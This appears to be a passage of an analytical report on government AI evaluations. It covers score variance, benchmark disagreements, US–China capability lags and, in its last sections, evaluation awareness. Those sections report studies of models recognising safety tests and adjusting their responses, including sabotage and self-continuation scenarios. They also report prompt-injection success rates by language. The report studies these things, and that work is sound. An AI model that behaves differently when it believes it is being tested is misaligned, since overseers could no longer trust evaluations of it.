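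The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. A program that accepts only "18", for example, may mark "18 eggs" as wrong. The programs also set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Once the teams had fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so nearly the whole gap had come from the testers' software.

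The British score was 94.8%, with a margin of 0.6 points. If the published margins are standard errors, the British score is about two standard errors below the American one. The teams used the same benchmark, so luck in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. The British team apparently gave the model different worked examples, which may explain some of it.

The teams deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (roughly, how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gives).

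| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The American team, which had spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark, scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. It changed both the instructions and the reasoning, so it is unclear which change helped. Both scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to the model's best performance.

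The institutes also used two software platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Singapore probably ran GSM8K on Moonshot and the Americans on Inspect. If so, their final scores of 96.2% and 96.4% suggest that the platform matters little when the settings match.

### Prompts, scaffolds and other settings

Formatting probably also explains much of the 5–10% drop in GLM-5.2's mathematics scores when CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended prompt. CAISI doesn't say whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original score, but the two are almost the same for scores above 95%. Across the 143 problems in the three benchmarks, the drop would be roughly 7 to 14 problems.

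CAISI doesn't measure how much the instructions, scaffold and token budget each contribute to the relatively low scores it reports on SWE-Bench Verified. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models that CAISI tested in the same way, but not for comparison with a developer's own figures.

GLM-5.2 has two different scores on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark. CAISI reported 21.4% on 8 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% on 23 July. Neither document explains the difference. For the 8 July score, CAISI used its own version of the benchmark, with a 300-message limit and an option called AutoNudge. The joint assessment doesn't list its settings, so any of these may have changed.

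Chance could also explain the gap, which equals about 17 of the 656 attack stages. If both scores had the standard error of 0.9 points that CAISI published for the first, the gap would be about twice its standard error. The real error is probably larger, because the stages aren't independent. The gap is too small to affect the comparison with Kimi K3, which scored 32% in the joint test.

The third joint exercise tested several settings more systematically. On the hacking benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, the institutes changed one setting at a time and made ten attempts at each task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report these average success rates on Intercode:

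| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| With extra instructions on reasoning | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning and a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

The more elaborate prompts didn't help either model, although step-by-step reasoning was part of the best-scoring prompt in the 2024 pilot. On Cybench, where both models solved at most about a tenth of the tasks, average scores changed by no more than 1.5 points. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of all the hacking runs found no significant effect from the prompts, so the extra instructions may have made no real difference.

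Removing a tool also had surprisingly little effect on success. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. But on Intercode this workaround increased Model E's token use about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. With a tight token budget, the same change could have made the agents fail many more tasks.

Temperature affected only one of the models. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more different commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, probably because its other settings excluded unlikely words at every temperature. (The exercise's list of recommendations names Model F as the sensitive one, which contradicts the detailed analysis and looks like a slip.)

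A result like this may not apply to other kinds of test, even for the same model. The South Korean team ran the fraud and data-leak tasks on a different model, Model A, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant differences in the pass rate.

### How much does a larger budget help?

To study token budgets, Seah and colleagues reused the records of completed attempts and checked whether the model would have finished each one within a smaller budget. For example, an attempt that succeeded after 900,000 tokens counts as a success with a budget of 1 million and as a failure with 500,000. This gives success rates for smaller budgets without new runs.

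Both models gained little from token limits above 1 million. Model F had already solved more than half of the Intercode tasks with 125,000 tokens. Model E tended to repeat itself and gained almost nothing from a limit above 2.5 million.

UK AISI got very different results with stronger models. The best ones complete The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts with 100 million tokens, but no model has completed it with fewer than 30 million. Success rates on the narrow hacking tasks also rise when the token limit is raised above 2.5 million.

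A higher token limit helps only if the model keeps making progress, and it can help more on a 20-hour attack than on a short puzzle. The point at which extra tokens stop helping therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a limit that was ample for the models of 2025 may be much too low for later ones.

### Does the language matter?

In the second exercise, Singapore's institute sent the requests to the two models in ten languages, and the members judged whether the replies were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of the English results.

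The differences were much larger for some attacks. Japan's institute ran the models itself and found that prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

In Singapore's run, at least one model had an acceptability rate of about 50% on the Japanese version of these attacks. Japan's figure of 63.7% implies an acceptability rate of at most 36%. If both figures describe the same model, they differ by about 14 points. But Singapore's figure is based on human judgments and Japan's apparently on automatic ones, so the difference may come from the grading rather than from the separate run.

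Averages across subjects can hide differences between languages. Both models' overall results in French were within about one point of their results in English. But they did 6 to 8 points better in French on requests for private information, and 8 to 10 points better in English on prompt injections.

Most of these differences seem to come from the models. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language arose because the replies differed in content. In other cases the replies were similar but the judges disagreed. For example, the French and English annotators read much the same account of how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to act on.

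A translated request may also test something different from the original. One prompt treated the use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a possible breach of copyright. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. Helping with the request would therefore not have breached copyright in Canada.

#### Agents in nine languages

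In the third exercise, the gaps between languages were wider when models worked as agents. Pass rates on the fraud and data-leak tasks ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages for Model A, and from 14% to 35% for Model B. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models. The French team reported that Model A passed 51% of tasks in French and 60% in English, while Model B passed 35% in French and 24% in English.

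Each of these figures comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. A ten-point gap between two languages is, on its own, fairly weak evidence of a real difference. The 24-point range for Model A is harder to explain by chance, although translation errors may account for some of it. In some tasks, a translator had changed a name in the instructions but not in the software tool the agent needed, and the tool failed.

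The teams differ even on Model A's English pass rate, which the Canadian team reports as 57.1%, three points below the French team's figure. This may be because the French team left out tasks that nobody could judge. If Model A passed 89 tasks, its pass rate would be 57% with all 156 tasks counted but 60% with only 148 counted.

#### Graders in different languages

The reliability of AI graders also varied by language. In the second exercise, the grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5% or less. Japan's institute broke down the results for 400 requests:

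| | AI grader | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, acceptable replies | 90% | 80% |
| Model 2, acceptable replies | 97% | 93% |
| Model 1, refusals | 17% | 38% |
| Model 2, refusals | 38% | 56% |

The grader rated both models as safer than human annotators did, and it overrated Model 1, the weaker one, by more. Human annotators put Model 2 about 13 points ahead, while the grader put it about 8 points ahead. The grader also missed more than half of Model 1's refusals. Models tend to avoid blunt refusals in Japanese, as they do in French, Korean and Farsi, so a grader that looks for an explicit "I can't help" may miss the indirect ones.

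The direction of this error varies by language. In Kiswahili, the AI grader recorded significantly more refusals than people did, so a correction based on the Japanese results would make the Kiswahili results less accurate.

Disagreement was higher in the third exercise, at 15–36% across languages for one grader and 23–41% for the other. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agents' work is harder to judge than a written reply, and the models and tasks were also different. Part of the rise may also reflect a change in what the human annotators saw. In the second exercise, they could see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreement, while the third kept those verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

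### The same test, run again

A model can also get a different score when nobody changes anything. On 49% of Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, and the same was true of Model F on 57%. In UK AISI's earlier results on GAIA, another set of agent tasks, however, models mostly either always succeeded or always failed on a given task. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful on some benchmarks than on others.

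The average over all 79 Intercode tasks varies less between runs than the result on any one task, because lucky and unlucky attempts partly cancel out. With the prompt that included a worked example, Model F's average score still had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs. With that much variation, two single runs would differ by more than 10 points about a fifth of the time. Two averages of ten runs each would differ by more than 5 points only about 4% of the time.

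Seah and colleagues found that, on these benchmarks, the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten. This doesn't show that five are enough for a cyber range, where a tester may have only one long task. If a model's true success rate on The Last Ones is 60%, a tester who runs it only once has a 40% chance of reporting that it failed.

The official language tests provide little evidence on whether repeated runs give the same result. In the second exercise, Singapore's institute ran the English requests three times and the Japanese ones twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run. The reported results of the fraud and data-leak tests also come from single runs. Annotators noticed that agents sometimes complied with one task and refused a similar one for no obvious reason, but without repeats it is hard to tell whether the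 difference was due to wording or chance.

#### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind has built a benchmark to measure this kind of inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four closely related ones. For one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

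The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires consistent success. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the drop among the best models is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower score mostly shows how a 3% error rate affects someone who needs the model to be right every time, rather than a hidden weakness.

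The benchmark also probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved images, which play little part in the official hacking tests. Google develops some of the models in the comparison, so this is a developer's test rather than an independent one. The results still show that inconsistency isn't limited to long or difficult tasks.

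### Which change matters most?

In the official data, the token budget affects results on long agent tasks more than any other factor. Changing it can move the strongest models from 0% to 60% or 70% on The Last Ones. The margin of error is wide with ten attempts, but the effect would be large even at the low end.

On shorter tests, the biggest differences come from language and grading. Switching from English to Japanese raised the success rate of prompt injections against one model by 37 points, and changing the grader shifted some small sets of results by even more. Changing the prompt or the method of reading answers typically shifted results by about 5 to 10 points, which is still more than the gap between the best models on many benchmarks.

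This order is only approximate, because the figures come from different models and tasks, and some are the most extreme results in their exercise. The hierarchical analysis in the third exercise is the best direct comparison, since it covers several settings on the same hacking tasks. In that analysis, the choice of benchmark mattered more than the prompt, tools, temperature or token limit. But it included only two fairly weak models, which couldn't make use of a larger budget, and it didn't cover language or graders.

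The effect of the tester is the least certain. On GSM8K, the three institutes' scores were within two points of one another after they aligned their methods, so most of the apparent disagreement between testers came from differences in settings. There is no equivalent figure for agents. In the third exercise, the institutes used baseline runs to make their set-ups consistent, then divided the different settings among themselves. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published a single set of scores, which doesn't show how much their results would have differed if each had worked alone.

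## Do models from different developers, and different test suites, give the same picture?

A new test suite can reverse the order of two models even when the same institute runs both suites. CAISI's July 2026 results include two pairs that change places. In this table, the last column divides the gap by its standard error, and a value below about 2 could easily be due to chance:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Other model | Gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
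|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 70.5 | Mythos Preview, 65.6 | +4.9 | 1.3 |
| ExploitBench (browser attacks) | 40.7 | Mythos Preview, 57.2 | −16.5 | 10.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78.0 | Opus 4.8, 60.7 | +17.3 | 3.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81.0 | Opus 4.8, 87.1 | −6.1 | 2.6 |

The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 does seem to reverse between the two software benchmarks, so a company choosing between them for coding would pick a different model depending on which benchmark it used.

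The evidence on Mythos Preview is weaker. Its lead on ExploitBench is unlikely to be luck, even if the true standard errors are about 3 points rather than the 1.1 CAISI publishes. GPT-5.5's lead on the hacking puzzles may be luck. But the two gaps differ by 21 points, more than three times the standard error of that difference, so Mythos Preview's advantage depends on the kind of hacking.

UK AISI's results fit the same pattern. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the institute's expert-level puzzles, and Mythos Preview completed the long network attack more often, though neither difference would be convincing alone.

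### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The largest disagreement between a developer and a government tester is over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded on 1 May that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Random error can't explain a six-month disagreement. If GPT-5 is near DeepSeek's 800 points on CAISI's ability scale, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, DeepSeek's margin of error of ±28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

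DeepSeek and CAISI also agree about the one test on which CAISI checked the company's figures, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They differ over which tests to include. CAISI's own scores for DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 support both accounts:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
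| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (estimate) | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

DeepSeek matched Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics questions, as the company claimed, but did worse on software, hacking and abstract puzzles.

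CAISI's chart overstates the contrast between the two suites. It compares the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose with benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which, according to the caption, DeepSeek lags. The eight-month estimate is fairer because it uses the whole suite.

Other Chinese developers have also made claims that look weaker on official tests. Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability did not hold up on PortBench. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). None of the 35 benchmarks tested hacking. A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the best American models in that area.

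CAISI's reports don't show that Chinese developers exaggerate more than American ones, because CAISI compares DeepSeek's and Z.ai's claims with its own measurements but doesn't do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Why do the suites disagree?

Selective reporting is the simplest explanation, and the table above supports it. Without falsifying anything, a developer that reports mostly the tests on which its model does well will make the model look newer than it would on an institute's broader suite.

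Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, is harder to establish. If it inflated scores, the affected models would do relatively worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. DeepSeek's results partly fit this pattern, because its two largest deficits against Opus 4.6 are on CAISI's two held-out benchmarks.

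But its deficit is nearly as large on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Two American models show the same contrast between public and private software tests. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 2 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 18 on the private PortBench. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score rose from 79% to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified but only from 60% to 61% on PortBench.

As with GLM-5.2, either leaked answers or PortBench's greater difficulty could explain these patterns. A developer can also train a model on tasks similar to those in a popular benchmark without using the real questions. That would raise the public score more than the private one, but some of the added skill would be real.

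The scaffold and token budget probably explain less of the disagreement. They hardly matter for science and mathematics questions, which the models answer directly. For the agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and the same weighted token budget. DeepSeek might do better with an agent built for it, but Opus 4.6 might also do better with its own.

UK AISI provides some direct evidence on the effect of token budgets. It compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same closed models both times. A budget 20 times as large therefore did not change the estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, at least for short hacking tasks.

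The last possible explanation is how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the results, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. A simple average of the scores in the table shows the effect:

| Weighting | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain equally | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
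| Each domain equally, without ARC-AGI-2 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 5.3 |
| Each benchmark equally | 72.1 | 76.9 | 4.8 |

These averages are only a rough guide, because CAISI uses item response theory, which also accounts for each task's difficulty. They suggest that Opus 4.6 stays ahead of DeepSeek under reasonable weights, though the size of the gap changes. Science and mathematics would need about 90% of the total weight for the two models to score equally, compared with 40% in CAISI's scheme.

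### How many months behind?

Officials and journalists often turn these scores into a time lag. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private company's weighted average of many benchmarks, gives much shorter lags than CAISI does. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which yaroslavvb published on a personal website, uses the index to calculate the lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. scaling01 calculates the lag for Kimi K3 using both that index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds with a form of item response theory.

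| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index | UK AISI, hacking | CAISI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | – | 5 on short tasks, over 7 on a network attack | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | – | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on a network attack | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months | – | – |

These are differences in release dates between each Chinese model and an American one that performed about as well. (The figure for DeepSeek on the network attack is a minimum, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the frontier.)

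The test suites disagree partly because they emphasize different subjects. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, according to scaling01, who considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. CAISI gives at least a fifth of the weight to hacking, where Chinese models do poorly.

Two governments' results agree more closely when they test the same subject. CAISI and UK AISI used largely different hacking tasks, but both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's longer attack gave a less favourable result for GLM-5.2.

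#### Counting from which date?

The estimated lag of Chinese models behind American ones can also vary by months depending on which release it is measured from. On Epoch AI's scale, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if the lag is measured from GPT-5's release, and five months behind if it is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

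CAISI measures the lag from the release of the model that DeepSeek matched. Epoch AI measures it from the last date on which the best model was not significantly better than today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI's method gives a shorter lag whenever the frontier did not advance for a while after the matching model came out.

Epoch AI also uses a lenient test for whether an open-weight model has caught up. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model passes if it beats the older model in at least 5% of them. Under this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The lag would be six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. The rule may therefore account for about half of the gap between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight, and the starting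 date could explain the other two months.

The estimates also compare different groups of models. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. American open-weight models count as open in the first comparison and as American in the second. By 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the two comparisons had become more similar.

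All of these estimates are backward-looking, but a government might care more about how long its lead will last. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, even though Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the backward-looking measure.

#### Is the gap growing?

CAISI's May chart shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* sets it against the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed fairly constant. Other measures disagree about the direction too:

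- UK AISI found a narrower gap in hacking, with a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent open-weight models compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.
- Epoch AI's lag for open-weight models grew slightly, from three months to four.
- On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, the best Chinese model's deficit fell from about 15% early in 2026 to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated this, as reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

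CAISI's evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than its evidence that a gap exists. CAISI fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models, and a few releases can change a line's slope considerably. It doesn't publish a test of whether the two lines diverge. The lag it reported for GLM-5.2 in July was also about two months shorter than the one it reported for DeepSeek in May. But the July suite no longer included abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek had done especially badly, so the shorter lag may partly reflect the change in tests.

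Release dates also make rankings harder to compare. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models, not because it had become any worse.

The index had suggested a small, steady gap, but by late November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the wider gap partly to stronger American releases and partly to tests added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6–7 months, which is within or close to the upper end of the range UK AISI had found for GLM-5.2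 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Do CAISI's comparisons serve a policy?

The Decoder says CAISI probably has a political agenda. This is a reasonable charge, because the centre's official tasks include helping to secure American dominance of international standards, and the size of the American lead over China matters in Washington. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington wanted stricter export controls to widen the lead and make a slowdown easier.

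It is less clear which result a biased tester would want. A wide gap suggests that export controls are working, and a narrow one suggests that the country needs more of them. CAISI's methods are therefore better evidence of whether it is biased than its conclusions are.

CAISI replies in the DeepSeek evaluation that it committed to its suite beforehand and didn't choose benchmarks according to the results. If true, this rules out one serious form of bias, but the evaluation doesn't link to a dated record that outsiders could check. Committing beforehand also wouldn't prevent CAISI from choosing subjects in which it expected American models to do well.

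There are better reasons to trust the broad finding that Chinese models lag. CAISI published several results that favour Chinese developers, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on most benchmarks, and that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Dropping abstract reasoning in July probably helped Chinese models, though adding ExploitBench probably hurt them. The strongest reason is that UK AISI and Epoch AI also found Chinese models months behind, so the lag itself is well supported. Their estimates are somewhat shorter than CAISI's figure of eight months, which depends more on CAISI's choices.

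### Are developers compared alike?

CAISI switched off the American models' filters for its July capability tests, which is fair if the aim is to compare what the companies can build. But this overstates the difference for ordinary users. With filters on, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 may block a hacking task that the weaker GLM-5.2 would attempt, so a criminal with a normal account might get more help from GLM-5.2.

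The May evaluation of DeepSeek doesn't say whether the American models had their filters on. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the hacking puzzles in May and 70.5% in July, so CAISI probably used the same unfiltered version both times, or even the same runs.

CAISI is also more likely to get the settings wrong for the Chinese models, which it runs on its own servers, than for the American ones, which it reaches through commercial cloud services. It checked its results against the developers' own scores only on question-and-answer tests, not on the agent tasks where the gaps are largest. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

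Both institutes may therefore understate what Chinese models can do, but probably not by enough to account for the gap. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 31 points on the hacking puzzles and by 36 on PortBench, and settings are unlikely to explain differences that large.

Other choices can instead make American developers look closer to their Chinese rivals than they are. Epoch AI warns that its index leaves out models without enough public results, and leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which an estimate based on released models would miss.

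#### What counts as equal cost?

Equal token budgets cost different amounts on different models, so a buyer with a fixed budget might see a different ranking. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

UK AISI found that on the hacking tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both completed every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

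The choice of American model explains much of the contrast. CAISI excluded models that cost significantly more per token than DeepSeek or did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI chose a model of similar hacking ability, regardless of price. For technical reasons, CAISI also had to leave its only held-out benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, out of its cost comparison, so the comparison uses only public ones.

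### Which differences persist?

CAISI has compared three Chinese models from three companies with the leading OpenAI model of the time. The gaps, in percentage points, are remarkably similar:

| Comparison | Hacking | Repairing software | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5, late 2025 | −34 | −7 | −3 | +1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | −39 | −7 | −5 | −3 |
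| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, July 2026 | −31 | −6 | −4 | −1 |

In the hacking column, the first comparison, from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, uses the public puzzle set Cybench, and the other two use CTF-Archive-Diamond. The remaining columns use SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA (its Diamond subset in the later evaluations) and SMT 2025. The large deficit in hacking persisted when the benchmark, Chinese developer and American model changed.

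Part of the American lead is specific to OpenAI. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 22 points in July, while Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by only 9. On ExploitBench, however, the two American models are within 3 points of each other, and both are at least 16 points ahead of GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI found the newer Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 in both of their joint hacking tests, but still well behind the leading American models.

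The near-tie in mathematics is limited evidence of equal ability, because CAISI's mathematics benchmarks are saturated. In early results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's much harder problem set, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older.

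## What can a government test not establish?

Official scores measure how one version of a model behaved on a set of tasks while a government was testing it. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether a product is safe to release. A test may not show that, even if the testers make no mistakes.

### Models may recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It distorts a score only if the model behaves differently as a result, and that change in behavior is harder to measure than the recognition.

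*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Two of its authors work at UK AISI. The team collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether somebody needed the answer or only wanted to score it. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1.

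The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored higher than their predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models detect tests unprompted, since a model that can't detect a test when asked probably won't detect one unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified.

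Small score differences between models mean little here. Questions that suit one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. In a smaller experiment, every model also rated real conversations written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini, so a ranking can change with the source of the conversations.

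#### What UK AISI found

UK AISI has measured how often models bring up the possibility of a test unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. They also counted how often the models mentioned a possible test or an attempt to manipulate them:

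| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI couldn't see its reasoning, so it may have noticed just as often. The rates also depend on which versions of a conversation the tester counts. If the model became suspicious, the software could rewind the conversation and try another approach. Counting only the last version of each conversation generally gives a lower rate.

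The institute copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the simulation realistic. On ordinary coding tasks, models could hardly distinguish the simulation from records of UK AISI's own work with Claude Code. The best model picked out the simulated transcript in 62% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios as simulated much more easily, often because the situations were so sensitive.

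A more realistic computer environment doesn't solve that problem, because the model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues reply that a model might be just as suspicious if it were given the same task in real work, in which case the test would still be representative. That seems right if both situations contain the same clues. But a model that had worked inside a company for weeks might have good evidence that its situation was real.

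In another experiment, an agent worked out that it was in a test environment, partly from what it knew about UK AISI's work. UK AISI warns that removing more detail may not prevent this, because an empty environment can itself look like a test.

#### Neo Research's figures

Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, published much higher rates in June 2026. It used a version of an Anthropic test with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports these scores for evaluation awareness:

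| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

A pre-release version of Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned a test in only 12.7–17.1% of UK AISI's scenarios. The two studies used different scenarios and measures, so both figures could be right, but neither is a fixed property of the model.

A low score isn't necessarily reassuring, either. According to The Next Web, the score counts cases in which a model recognised the scenario and adjusted its response. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning showed that it also recognised the scenario as fictional, but it did not consistently act on this, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning. The article doesn't explain how Neo Research established that a response had changed. That would require a comparison with what the model does when it believes the situation is real.

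### Does recognition change behaviour?

Souly and colleagues found that models often said they might be in a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as though the situation were real. A model's stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that it acted on that suspicion.

In several earlier experiments, other researchers suppressed the awareness of being tested inside models. This made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, which suggests that they had been behaving well because of the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly different explanation.

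Researchers looked for neurons (individual units in a model's network) whose activity changed when the model wrote that it might be in a test. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their normal average activity. Across several models and benchmarks, this cut the share of responses containing such remarks from 12.6–51.8% to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

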